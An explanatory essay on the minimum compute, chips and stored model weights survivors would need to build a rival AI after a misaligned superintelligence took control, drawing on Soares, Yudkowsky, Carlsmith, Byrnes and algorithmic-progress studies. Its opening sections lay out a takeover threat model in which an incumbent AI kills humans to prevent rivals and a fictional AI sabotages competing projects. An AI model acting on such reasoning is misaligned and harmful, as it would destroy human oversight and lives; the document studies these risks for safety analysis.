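# The minimum compute, chips and stored model weights needed to build a rival AI

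## Why does it matter how little is needed to build a rival AI?

A superintelligence is a hypothetical AI that would outperform every human at almost every mental task. It would be misaligned if it pursued goals that conflict with what people want. Some researchers argue that a misaligned superintelligence, once in control, would kill everyone. One reason they give is that people who had built one superintelligence might build another, which could then threaten the first. The strength of that reason depends on how much equipment and know-how a group of survivors would need to build a rival.

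Here, the incumbent AI is the misaligned system that already holds control. A rival AI is one that humans build afterwards and that can threaten the incumbent or bargain with it, even if it could not win. This scenario assumes that a great deal has already gone wrong, and nobody has shown that it will. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, points out that no one yet knows how hard it is to align a superintelligence, whether a misaligned one would manage to seize power, or how the world will change before one exists. The argument about rivals assumes pessimistic answers to all three questions and is about what the incumbent would do next.

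### The argument from a second superintelligence

Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, opens *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023) with an argument about resources. He considers an AI that is wholly indifferent to people. It could burn living things for energy. The sun contains far more energy, and if the AI enclosed the sun to collect its output, the Earth would freeze. Soares sees no reason for the AI to choose between the two sources. He argues that it would use the biosphere too, as long as it gained more energy than it spent.

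Soares thinks these points are sufficient, but adds another about rivals. If humanity has just built one superintelligence, it could build another unless something stopped it. Humans alone might have no chance against the first one, but "the next superintelligence humanity builds could in principle be a problem". On this account, the AI kills people because of what they might do, regardless of how useful their atoms are. Soares also claims that killing people would be easier than monitoring them, though some commenters dispute this.

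The argument about rival AIs matters most to readers who find the resource argument weak. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, guessed in a comment under the post that killing humans would give an AI between a trillionth and a billionth more resources. He thought keeping the Earth livable would slow the AI's expansion by closer to a month than a year. If the gain is that small, even a weak preference for leaving people alive could outweigh it. But an existing AI that lost a conflict with a rival, or had to bargain its way out of one, might give up a sizeable share of everything it controls. Christiano also expects that guarding against humans would take few resources, at least for a very powerful AI. So part of the disagreement is about how hard it would be to guard against humans, which depends on what the AI would have to guard.

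Other commenters doubted that a single AI would be in charge. Someone replied that several AIs would very likely coordinate to disempower humans, so they would look like one AI to humans. "Incumbent" can include such a coalition, provided its members act together towards humans.

Soares returned to the subject with Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's co-founder, in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book's website says that chapter 5, *Its Favorite Things*, addresses why an AI would wipe out humans. The main reason given there seems to be resource use. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) explains the danger through orangutans, whose forests people clear because they want the land, not because they bear the animals ill will. According to the Books That Slay study guide, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies Summary and Analysis*, the book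 also argues that a superintelligence would treat humans as potential threats because they could shut it down or build rivals. The guide also retells the book's fictional takeover, in which an AI named Sable sabotages competing AI projects and corrupts their training well before it becomes superintelligent.

Yudkowsky has made the point in interviews too. The episode notes to Modern Wisdom's *Why Superhuman AI Would Kill Us All* (2025) list three ways in which humans might die: as a side effect of the AI's industry, because their atoms are useful, or because they could cause trouble with nuclear weapons or a competing superintelligence. ForkLog's *AI Expert Warns of Superintelligent AI Threats* reports a similar remark from another podcast, that a superintelligence might kill humans deliberately to prevent competing systems from emerging. Both sources give the rival as one reason among several.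 Evidence that survivors could easily build one would strengthen a conclusion that Yudkowsky and Soares already hold on other grounds, but the resource argument would not be affected even if survivors could never do so.

### The quantity the argument depends on

Spelled out, the argument needs four claims to hold:

1. Some humans survive the takeover with the means to build a powerful AI, or could regain those means.
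2. Some of them would try, or the incumbent could not be confident that they wouldn't.
3. The AI they built could cost the incumbent something substantial.
4. Killing people would be the cheapest reliable way to prevent this.

Soares argues that people would have the means to build a rival AI because humanity will already have built the first one. But humanity will have done so with working chip factories, large data centres, an electricity grid and thousands of engineers who could talk to one another freely. Survivors of a takeover might have none of these. They would have some new advantages, since they would know that building such an AI is possible, may know which methods worked, and may find copies of finished AI models on surviving disks. The first success is therefore weak evidence about whether people could succeed again with a small fraction of the equipment.

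An estimate of the smallest combination of hardware, methods, stored models, people and undisturbed time needed to build a rival AI would settle how much an incumbent AI has to remove to be safe from one. If the minimum includes a working chip factory and a data centre that draws as much power as a city, an incumbent could find and remove a modest number of conspicuous objects, and the people left behind would pose no danger of this kind. One commenter on Soares's post suggested on similar grounds that an AI would find it easier to destroy technological infrastructure than to kill everybody, since eight billion "cavemen" would not put together a superintelligence any time soon. But if the minimum is one household computer, a storage drive and a clever person with ten years to spare, almost any surviving group with electricity might be able to build a rival, and an incumbent that wanted to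 be safe would have to search homes all over the world.

The real minimum presumably lies somewhere in between, and it isn't a single number, because its parts can substitute for one another. A group with few chips can run them for longer. Better methods reduce the amount of calculation needed, and starting from a stored model can avoid most of it. People can be only partly replaced, since a capable model might stand in for some missing experts, but somebody has to keep the machines running. Time is the part that depends most on the incumbent, since a project that needs thirty years is feasible only if nobody interrupts it.

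### Training, weights and computing power

A current AI model is, for practical purposes, a very long list of numbers called weights, together with a fairly short program that uses them. The weights determine how the model turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Developers obtain the weights through a process called training, which AI Frontiers describes. The weights start out random, so the outputs are useless. A program feeds the model an example, checks the output against the correct answer, and shifts each weight slightly in whichever direction makes the correct answer more probable. It repeats this billions of times. Kraus notes that training a large language model takes months and trillions of words of text.

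Inference means running the finished model, with its weights fixed, to get answers or actions from it. Anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable hardware can therefore run the model without the money, data or staff that went into making it. Most leading companies keep their weights secret, but the developer of an open-weight model lets anyone download them, so copies end up on machines the developer doesn't know about.

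Post-training is further training of a model after its long initial phase. Developers use it to turn a general predictor of text into something that follows instructions, writes working programs or carries out long tasks. They often use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem many times and the training program strengthens whatever led to success. Post-training has usually needed far less computation than the initial phase, though developers have been increasing the amount.

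Researchers compare all this work by counting arithmetic operations. A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one addition or multiplication of decimal numbers. Researchers measure a training run in FLOP and a chip's speed in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). The H100, a data-centre chip from Nvidia, performs about 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s (a million billion) in the number format common in training. Analysts add up different kinds of chip in H100-equivalents, so a chip half as fast as an H100 counts as half of one. The unit leaves out memory and the speed of the links between chips, either of which can be the real obstacle for a small group.

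A worked example shows how far apart training and inference lie. Take a model with 500 billion weights, all of which take part in every calculation, and train it on 10 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). By a standard rule of thumb, training costs about six FLOP per weight per token:

6 × (5 × 10<sup>11</sup>) × 10<sup>13</sup> = 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP

Chips reach only part of their top speed during training. At 40 percent of that speed, one H100 would need roughly 2,400 years for this run, 100 would need about 24 years if they lasted that long, and 10,000 would need just under three months.

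Inference takes about two FLOP per weight for each token of output, or 10<sup>12</sup> FLOP per token for this model. An H100 could do that much arithmetic in a thousandth of a second. Memory is the harder constraint. At two bytes per weight, the model takes up a thousand gigabytes, and an H100 has 80, so holding the weights takes thirteen chips. Compressing the weights would lower that number. Even without compression, a group that already had the weights would need thirteen chips, whereas the original developer needed thousands.

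The compute requirement for a given level of ability is the amount of training computation needed to reach it. This requirement depends on the date, because better methods and data lower it over time.

### Three routes and three targets

The gap between thirteen chips and ten thousand is the reason to keep apart the routes by which survivors might obtain an AI.

Running a stored model unchanged takes the fewest resources of any way to build a rival AI. It requires a surviving copy of the weights, the software to run them, enough memory, and power. The rival has whatever abilities the model had when it was saved.

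A group could also improve a stored model by adding skills through post-training, training it on the outputs of a stronger model, or building better software around it. All of these methods start from an enormous training run that somebody else has paid for. How much they can add is uncertain, and probably depends on whether the model nearly has a skill or lacks it altogether.

Of all the routes, training a new model from scratch takes the most resources, including data, a large amount of computation and people who know how to keep a training run from failing. But the group doesn't have to depend on a surviving model file, and it isn't limited by the choices of the old model's designers.

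The survivors might likewise be aiming at different kinds of AI. A modest target is a model as good as the best open-weight one at the end of 2026. A more ambitious target is a model that can do AI research unaided, which means proposing improvements to AI systems, testing them and acting on the results without expert help. The most demanding target is a model that can challenge an AI already in control. Only this last kind is a rival AI in the sense Soares's argument requires, but the other two matter because they might lead to it. In particular, an AI that can do research could supply expertise that a small group lacks.

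| Target | Run a stored model | Improve a stored model | Train from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| As good as today's best open model | Enough, if a copy survives | Needed only if the surviving copy is a weaker model | Means repeating a very large computation, perhaps with cheaper methods |
| Does AI research unaided | Enough only if a stored model already has the ability | Works if post-training can add what the model lacks | Depends on a compute requirement that has no agreed value |
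| Can contest the incumbent | Enough only if a stored model is already that strong | Depends on how far improvement can go on the group's hardware, and on the incumbent | Depends on the incumbent as well as on the cost of training |

An estimate of what one target requires does not carry over to the next. Suppose somebody shows that thirteen chips can run the best open model. That would not show whether the model can do research unaided. If it can't, adding that ability might take a few weeks of post-training or a thousand times the original computation, and the chip count doesn't indicate which. An AI that can do research is still some way from being able to contest the incumbent, because research takes chips and time, and a group in hiding may be short of both.

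The best open model of 2026 is a fixed standard, so every improvement in method reduces the compute needed to match it. But if the incumbent keeps improving, the compute needed to contest it could rise even while the requirement for every other target falls. A group that reached the 2026 standard after twenty years of work might then be further behind the incumbent than when it began.

The minimum needed to build a rival AI is whatever the least demanding workable route requires. Evidence that survivors could not train a large model from scratch therefore does little to reassure an incumbent if a stored model would serve them just as well. To conclude that a group is harmless, the incumbent would have to rule out every route to an AI that could challenge it, since any one workable route would make the group a threat.

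## What is the least computing power that could run or train a human-level AI?

Nobody has derived the minimum computing power for human-level intelligence from theory. Most estimates are instead based on how powerful a computer would have to be to do the work of the human brain, the one system that certainly has such intelligence. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so the answer might be small, but published estimates span many orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

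### Counting operations in the brain

The usual starting point is Joseph Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, consulted more than 30 experts and tried four methods. The one he trusts most counts signals between brain cells. Neurons send each other brief electrical pulses, or spikes, across junctions called synapses. His summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), puts the brain at 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> synapses and the average neuron at 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, so that

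(10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup>) × (0.1 to 1) = 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> spikes through synapses per second.

Carlsmith then allows 1 to 100 FLOP for each of these events, which gives 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s. One FLOP would cover a very simple model, in which a spike just nudges the receiving neuron by a fixed amount, and the rest leaves room for complications. Computing whether each neuron fires gives the same range, at 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s for each of 10<sup>11</sup> neurons. He guesses that this range also covers learning, and that the brain's slower chemical signals add little.

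The other methods give a sense of how loose all this is.

| Starting point | Estimate for the whole brain |
|---|---|
| Spikes through synapses | 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s |
| The retina, if it only detects edges and motion | 10<sup>12</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> calculations per second |
| The retina, from neural networks that predict its output | 10<sup>16</sup> to 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP/s |
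| The visual cortex, from programs that classify images | 10<sup>13</sup> to 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s |
| The energy cost of erasing information, at 20 watts | No more than about 7 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s, if the brain's operations resemble a computer's |

Carlsmith concludes that, given the right software, 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough to match the brain. One H100 runs at about that speed. He puts the chance that matching the brain takes more than 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s at less than 10 percent.

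Carlsmith estimates how much computing power would be enough, which may be more than the minimum. He compares this to counting the bricks in an old bridge, which shows how many are enough, though a better engineer might use fewer. He finds the reasons for a lower figure somewhat stronger than the reasons for a higher one, but warns that his choice of experts may have leaned towards low numbers. He also has little evidence from neuroscience to check his estimate against. Researchers have had a wiring map of the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* since 1986, but when he wrote, they still had no simulation that behaved like the worm across a wide range of conditions.

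Carlsmith also assumes that the computer has all the memory it needs and can move data fast enough to keep its arithmetic units busy. He says his figures don't directly show which actual machines would suffice.

### The case for a single gaming card

In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, estimates what hardware could run artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with a human's breadth of ability. He supposes that people already know how to build an AI that does science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann, and have had about three years to make it efficient. He gives a 75 percent probability that a high-end gaming PC from January 2023, with an Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card, could then run it at human speed or better. He gives an 85 percent probability that a high-end gaming PC on sale in 2033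 could run it at a fifth of human speed or more.

Byrnes uses Carlsmith's arithmetic with lower inputs. He thinks 10<sup>14</sup> synapses is a much better guess than 10<sup>15</sup>. He traces the higher figure to an unexplained number in a talk and a calculation with too much rounding up. His guess gives at most 10<sup>14</sup> spikes through synapses per second. He allows one FLOP for each spike, partly because one model of neurons that he finds plausible reduces their work to simple logic. The total is 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s, compared with 8.3 × 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP/s for an RTX 4090.

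Byrnes calls this a very conservative upper bound because he thinks programmers could do far better than imitate neurons. A laptop can multiply two numbers in a few steps, but it would take orders of magnitude longer to simulate every transistor of a pocket calculator doing the same multiplication. Similarly, if programmers understood what the brain's circuits compute, they could write that computation directly, which Byrnes guesses would reduce the computing power needed by a factor of about 100. He doesn't justify that number, but his bound doesn't rely on it.

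Other estimates are much lower or much higher. Yudkowsky once suggested that a superintelligence could probably fit human-level thought onto a 286, a chip from 1982, and that human programmers might eventually manage it on a home computer from 1995. Byrnes doubts the first claim, since a 286 can address only 16 megabytes of memory. When he wrote, the median forecast from 108 people on the forecasting site Metaculus was that an AI at human parity would need 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s five years after its first demonstration, more than three thousand times his figure. He suspects that a huge, inefficient model could pass the Metaculus test, which was easier than matching von Neumann.

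### Whether memory runs out first

To think at human speed, a computer also has to hold the model and read it quickly. Byrnes estimated that an adult brain stores at most about 10 gigabytes of information. He reasoned that about a tenth of the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, holds the sort of knowledge found in a language model such as OpenAI's GPT-3. He guessed that GPT-3 would compress to 100 gigabytes and still contain a hundred times more of that knowledge than any person has. That makes one gigabyte for a tenth of the cortex and ten for the whole. An RTX 4090 reads about 1,000 gigabytes per second, so it could read all 10 gigabytes 100 times a second.

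Byrnes raised the limit to 100 gigabytes in June 2024, after a commenter reminded him of Kim Peek, who reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. Byrnes says the correction makes little difference to his beliefs, because he had left room for errors of that size. But an RTX 4090 has 24 gigabytes of memory, so a model at the new limit would need five cards, or a lot of compression to fit on one.

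The stronger objections are to the whole method of counting stored information. One commenter accepted 10<sup>14</sup> synaptic events per second but argued that a graphics card can't perform them efficiently. The brain's connections are sparse, meaning that most possible links between neurons don't exist, whereas a graphics card reaches its top speed only on dense grids of numbers. To imitate a sparse network, a programmer has to fill the gaps with zeros, and the card has to do arithmetic on them too. The commenter estimated that this would mean updating 10<sup>15</sup> synapses, mostly zeros, 100 times a second, or 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s.

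The same commenter thought that memory bandwidth, the speed at which a card can read its memory, would also be a limit. A card normally loads a block of weights once and applies it to many inputs together. A single mind thinking one thought at a time has only one input to process, so the card must fetch about one byte for every operation. That requires 10<sup>14</sup> bytes per second, and an RTX 4090 supplies 10<sup>12</sup>, so reading the weights fast enough would take 100 cards. If each of 10<sup>14</sup> synapses needed its own byte, storing them would take over 4,000 cards.

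Another commenter, an engineer who works on chips for running AI models, started from 68 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each and estimated that the computation would need 17 H100s, or perhaps 48 after allowing for waste. But at one byte per connection, the weights would take up 68 terabytes, about twenty times what 48 cards can hold, so the engineer's final estimate was 960 data-centre cards costing roughly $50 million. David Dalrymple, one of the experts Carlsmith had consulted, argued separately for 1,000 FLOP per synapse per second, which would put the brain at 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s.

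Byrnes replied that all these counts assume copying the brain's wiring synapse by synapse, which an engineer has no reason to do. One small routine might replace a hundred neurons that act together. Existing programs for language, speech, vision and movement need between a hundred and a hundred thousand times less memory than 68 terabytes. Byrnes also estimated that, if language takes up a tenth of the cortex and a thought takes 0.3 seconds, the brain uses about 3 × 10<sup>12</sup> FLOP on the language part of a thought, ten times his estimate for a comparable step in GPT-3. He therefore doubts that the brain uses its many synapses to save on arithmetic. The commenter who had counted 100 cards redid the calculation and found that the brain and GPT-3 use about the same amount, which weakens Byrnes's argument but does not reverse it.

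Much of this depends on whether an AI needs the brain's storage capacity or only the knowledge it stores. As another commenter objected, Byrnes took for granted that a 2022 language model already holds everything that human-level language requires, which was the hardest part of the question. In his 2024 corrections, Byrnes accepted that spare capacity matters for learning. A brain may need to keep track of a great many unlikely hypotheses in case evidence later supports one, while a trained model can discard them. If he is right, the memory objection is more serious for training an AI than for running one, and a group might run a compressed model on a few cards that could never have trained it.

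### From running to training

The simplest estimate for training treats a human life as a training run. A billion seconds is about 32 years, so at Carlsmith's middle figure

10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s × 10<sup>9</sup> s = 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP.

Byrnes's lower rate gives 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. Both numbers are small by industry standards. GPT-4, which OpenAI trained mostly in 2022, took about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, or twenty lifetimes at the higher rate.

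Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Carlsmith's who used his figures to forecast when advanced AI would arrive, thought it quite likely that companies could already have paid for a run of this size, at between $30 million and $1 billion. None of them had produced a transformative AI, which she took as major evidence against the lifetime figure. Byrnes answers in *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"* that no amount of money lets a company run an algorithm that nobody has discovered. Both can be right, because the figure may describe the compute needed for the brain's method but not for any method that people have.

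The lifetime figure also leaves out the evolution that came before birth. Over hundreds of millions of years, evolution produced enormous numbers of nervous systems, most of which came nowhere near human intelligence. Cotra's forecast included an estimate of the computation in all of them, about 10<sup>41</sup> FLOP, which is seventeen orders of magnitude above one lifetime. That is surely more than engineers need, since evolution searched blindly and did not select specifically for intelligence. The lifetime figure is too low, because it counts one successful run of a finished design and leaves out the computation used in failed attempts and in finding the design.

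How much evolution contributed is disputed. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* (2026) argues that people learn quickly because they start with so much prior knowledge, some of it inherited. It describes an experiment in which Dubey and colleagues removed familiar cues from a simple video game, for example by turning objects into plain blocks and hiding which surfaces a player could stand on. People took under two minutes to finish the original game, but more than 20 when the main cues were masked together. The experiment doesn't show how much of the players' knowledge was inherited and how much they learned in childhood, but it does show that people never begin learning a new task from nothing. The post concludes that most ways of closing the gap between human and machine learning would need more computing than today's largest systems use.

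Byrnes thinks the inherited part must be fairly simple, because the instructions for building a brain have to fit in the genome. He points out that people born blind or deafblind are about as capable as anyone else, except where the missing sense matters directly, so abundant sensory data can't explain much of human intelligence either. He concedes that his opponents could coherently argue that the brain might be something like a language model with 100 trillion weights, which learns from little data because it is so large.

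Even if a human-level AI could run on one H100, the choice between these views would change the estimate of the compute needed to train it by seven orders of magnitude. Byrnes estimates in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* that raising a person to be a competent engineer at 20 takes about 20 times the computing of one year of that engineer's work. For AI, he cites an estimate by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, that the same ratio might be several hundred million. For an AI that runs at 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s, Karnofsky's ratio implies a training run of around 10<sup>31</sup> FLOP, or ten million lifetimes of computing.

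### The dispute over a radically cheaper method

Byrnes has since extended his claim from running to training. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he guesses that one consumer graphics card could train a human-level AI from scratch, with a thousandth of the computing that developers were using for language models in 2022. In practice, he expects researchers to use roughly ten H100s for a couple of weeks. At full speed, those chips would perform about 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, a hundredth of the lifetime figure. He thinks tens of thousands of groups around the world could use the method once it was known.

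This depends on a kind of AI that doesn't exist yet. Byrnes believes that language models lack a fairly simple principle, make up for it with computing power and engineering, and will never reach superintelligence. His evidence for the principle is the cortex, which he describes as a nearly uniform learning system that starts out random yet can learn languages, sciences and trades that didn't exist while it evolved. He expects most of the work to come before the new kind of AI first does something impressive, and superintelligence to take only 0 to 30 more person-years of research after that.

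Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, gave the fullest reply in the comments on *Foom & Doom 1*. He expects any new method to work badly before it works well, and to succeed first on a very large computer, where extra computing can make up for its faults. An early version might need a thousand times the computing of a human lifetime to match top experts, or 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP on the figures above. Reducing this to the brain's level would take years of further work. He thinks somebody with a far bigger cluster would have an AI that automates large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. He doesn't think a simple principle would change this, since the field took many years to develop modern language models even though a 30-page guide could explain their core.

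A second commenter added that evolution can only improve a design in small steps, each useful on its own, so the brain's method probably consists of many separate improvements that researchers would also find one by one. Someone else compared the brain to a steam engine, which engineers developed gradually from cruder machines. A person who copies a modern engine part by part may still see no movement until the last part is in place. Byrnes similarly thinks half-finished versions of the new method will do nothing that language models can't already do, so nobody will pay to run them at scale.

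Other estimates fall in between. A commenter on *Contra Yudkowsky on doom from foom 2* expects better software to bring one to three orders of magnitude of improvement before further progress has to wait for new hardware. One reader of the 2026 post on learning efficiency thought that even with the right method, a gaming card might need years or decades to train an adult-level AI. A hidden group might be able to wait that long if the card kept working.

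Greenblatt argues that an AI built on a huge cluster will come before one built on a gaming card. After a takeover, the first kind already exists, as the incumbent. The incumbent might well work out for itself how to build an AI on a gaming card. It would then know how little hardware a rival needs, but its discovery would not give any survivor the method.

### What the brain proves

The brain is good evidence that a small system can be enough, since it learns to do science within a few decades on 20 watts. *I am worried about near term non LLM AI developments* argues from the same fact that very efficient methods of continual learning must exist. Moving the method onto silicon might multiply the computing power needed by a hundred or a thousand, as the objectors to Byrnes calculate, but a thousand cards is still a small fraction of what a leading developer owns. For a group that had the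 right program, computing power would probably not be the hardest thing to get.

The program would still be hard to find. Byrnes reports that there are dozens of conflicting theories about what the layers of the cortex do, and that decades of work and billions of dollars have not settled the question. His guess that the new method is 5 to 25 years away assumes a worldwide field with good computers and open publication. A few survivors would have almost none of that, so their chances depend heavily on what was public when the incumbent took control. If somebody had already published a method that needs little compute, survivors with a handful of graphics cards might be able to use it. Otherwise, they would have to discover one themselves on those few cards.

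## How fast is the compute requirement falling?

Survivors who never discover the brain's method could still train an AI the way developers do now, which keeps getting cheaper. Part of the saving comes from better chips, and the rest comes from better methods and data, known as algorithmic progress. Algorithmic progress matters more to people who can't make new chips. Estimates of how much it cuts the compute requirement each year range from a factor of under 2 to about 60. After a decade, training would take hundreds of data-centre chips at the low end of that range and almost no compute at the high end.

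### Catch-up progress and frontier progress

To measure algorithmic progress, researchers compare training runs that reach the same score. If one run used a third of the FLOP of another from a year earlier, methods became 3 times as efficient in that year.

Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed to match a score that some model has already reached. Anyone can calculate it from release dates, test scores and estimates of training compute. Frontier progress is the improvement that better methods bring to the best model anyone can build. It is harder to measure because it depends on what an old method would have achieved with a modern amount of compute, and nobody has done that training run. Researchers usually estimate the result by training a series of small models with the old method and extrapolating.

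Catch-up progress is often faster. A follower knows the goal is achievable, may know roughly how the leader got there, and can use the leader's model to write training material. The first model to reach a score may also have used more compute than it needed. In February 2025, xAI's Grok 3 was the first model in one dataset to pass a certain score. About a week later, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed it too with far less estimated compute, though methods had not improved tenfold in that week.

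Survivors would be catching up if they tried to match the best open model of 2026, but building something better than any stored model would depend on frontier progress.

### Why the estimates differ

The usual starting point is a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and colleagues, who fitted a statistical model to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports their finding that the compute required for a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months (95 percent confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months). This means the requirement fell by a factor of about 2.7 a year, which later writers round to 3. The interval corresponds to a factor of roughly 2 to 6 a year, the same range given in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

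Ho's model treated all developers at a given date as equally skilled, which they weren't. Another researcher, Parker Whitfill, argued that this could badly distort the estimate, and that the true growth rate might be as little as a ninth of it. In a 2026 review for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, Ho called this argument "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

The 2024 paper also covers only the long initial phase of training, and its data end before post-training became important. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, studied models from 2023 to 2025. For each of a range of scores on an index that averages ten tests, Scher drew a line through the models that had reached that score with less compute than any before them. The median slope was a 16-fold fall in required compute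 per year. A weighted average, with weights that Scher set by judgement, was close to 60-fold.

Two models from the Chinese Qwen series illustrate such a rate. Qwen2.5-72B took about 8.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train. Seven and a half months later, a smaller Qwen3 model outperformed it with about 7.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP of training, an eleventh as much. But the newer model generates about seven times as many tokens on the same tests, so some of the compute has moved from training to inference.

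One critic objected that two inefficient models, Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, drove Scher's result. When Scher removed both, the weighted average fell from 57 to 44 and the median stayed at 16. The critic withdrew that objection but still thought the method unreliable, because the slopes ranged from 2 times a year at one score to 30,000 at another and seemed to depend heavily on minor choices in the analysis. Developers may also have tuned later models to the tests. The critic did agree that 3 times a year was too low for catch-up progress. For one high score, the critic forecast that the requirement would fall 13-fold over the following year, while Scher expected 20-fold. Scher is not confident in the exact number and gives an 80 percent interval of 2 to 200 times a year.

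Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to solve a different problem, which is that most tests become too easy within a year or two. They combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 tests, into a single scale of ability. Then they looked at three generations of Meta's Llama models. Models within a generation share their methods and data and differ mainly in compute, so their scores show how much ability extra compute buys. On average, ability rose by 0.168 units for each unit of the natural logarithm of compute. The best models also gained 0.297 units a year that extra compute didn't explain. To gain that much from compute alone, a developer would need to multiply it each year by

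e<sup>0.297 / 0.168</sup> ≈ 6.

This figure depends heavily on twelve Llama models. The Llama 2 generation alone gives a fall in the compute requirement by a factor of 4 per year, and Llama 3.1 gives a factor of 20. The full range is 1 to 50. Tracking the most efficient models over time, instead of the most capable, gives a factor of about 9.

Prices offer another way to estimate the rate. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of running a model at a given test score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year in 2024 and 2025. The factor was about 3 a year after the analysis was limited to open-weight models and the falling price of hardware was removed. Any company can offer open-weight models, so competition should keep profit margins thin. The result matches the older figure of 3, but this is weaker support than it looks because the study measured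 the cost of inference, not training. A small model that has learned from a large one is cheap to run, however much the large one cost to train.

Ho's review lists estimates that the compute needed for the initial phase of training falls by a factor of 1.1 to 300 each year. Ho's own best guess, which includes post-training, is a factor of about 10 a year, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 50.

### Better data or better methods?

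A rate of 10 times a year is hard to explain by changes in model design alone. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model released almost six years after GPT-2, should be about a million times as efficient, yet Ho points out that the two designs are fairly similar. Ho attributes much of the gain to data. Early developers trained on barely sorted web pages, while later ones filter the pages, pay experts to write new material, and use AI models to generate more.

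For *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) took one public dataset and one published recipe for building a model from each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained small models on combinations of the two, using up to 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP each. Replacing the 2019 data with the 2025 data reduced the compute requirement by a factor of 12.0, and replacing the 2019 recipe with the 2025 recipe reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Replacing both reduced it by a factor of about 15, or 1.57 per year. Most of the newer datasets are better selections from the same stock of web pages, so there is a limit to how much more anyone can gain this way.

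Hans Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026) removes the effect of data. It uses the records of a public contest in which programmers train a copy of the smallest GPT-2 model to a fixed accuracy as fast as they can on eight H100s. The contest fixes the data and the approximate size of the model, so an entrant can win only with better methods. Gundlach found that the results fit a rate of 1.6 times a year from 2019 to 2026, or about 2.2 with a rough allowance for better data. Some of the winning methods probably work only on models of that size.

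Steven Byrnes reaches similarly low numbers in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). He thinks that the Transformer, the design behind modern language models, was a very large improvement, but that changes to the core learning method since 2018 have added less than a factor of 10, or around 30 percent a year. As a check, he looks at nanochat, a small model by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that matches GPT-2. It costs $73 to train, whereas GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019. Byrnes guesses that this 600-fold saving breaks down as follows:

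6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (better learning methods) × 2.5 (better use of the chips) × 8 (better data) = 600.

Excluding hardware, the saving is 100-fold in seven years, or 1.9 times a year. Byrnes says he has no experience training language models and chose these factors to show that his account could fit. His main argument doesn't depend on those factors. He thinks the 8-month halving time is mostly an artefact of how Ho and colleagues measured progress, based on experiments that Gundlach and others ran in 2025.

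### Gains that grow with the size of the run

By Ho's 2024 estimate, language models became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) investigates where that progress came from. If the estimate is right, undoing the improvements in a modern model should remove the efficiency gain.

The researchers started with a small Transformer and replaced one modern component at a time with its older equivalent, measuring how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same accuracy. Most replacements raised the compute needed by a factor of less than 2. All the tested changes together, including the switch to the Transformer itself, accounted for a factor of 7.9, less than the 21.7 predicted by multiplying their separate gains. Adding other researchers' estimates for untested changes brought the total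 to about 76, which left a factor of 290 in the overall efficiency gain unexplained.

Gundlach and colleagues argue that some improvements save more compute as the training run gets bigger. Before the Transformer, developers used a design called the LSTM, which reads text one token at a time and carries forward a running summary. The researchers trained both designs at a range of sizes. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. When they extended the trend to the size of a large 2023 run, about 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, the gap grew to 352 times.

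A second change also saves more compute at larger sizes. Until 2022, developers followed a rule that put too much of a growing compute budget into adding weights and too little into adding data. The correction, called Chinchilla scaling, hardly matters for a small model but cuts the compute requirement by a factor of 3.7 at the 2023 size. The other improvements cut it by a factor of 2.6 at any size. Multiplied together, all these gains reduce the requirement by a factor of about 3,360, or 2.1 per year. On a logarithmic scale, the two changes whose savings grow with size account for 88 percent of the total.

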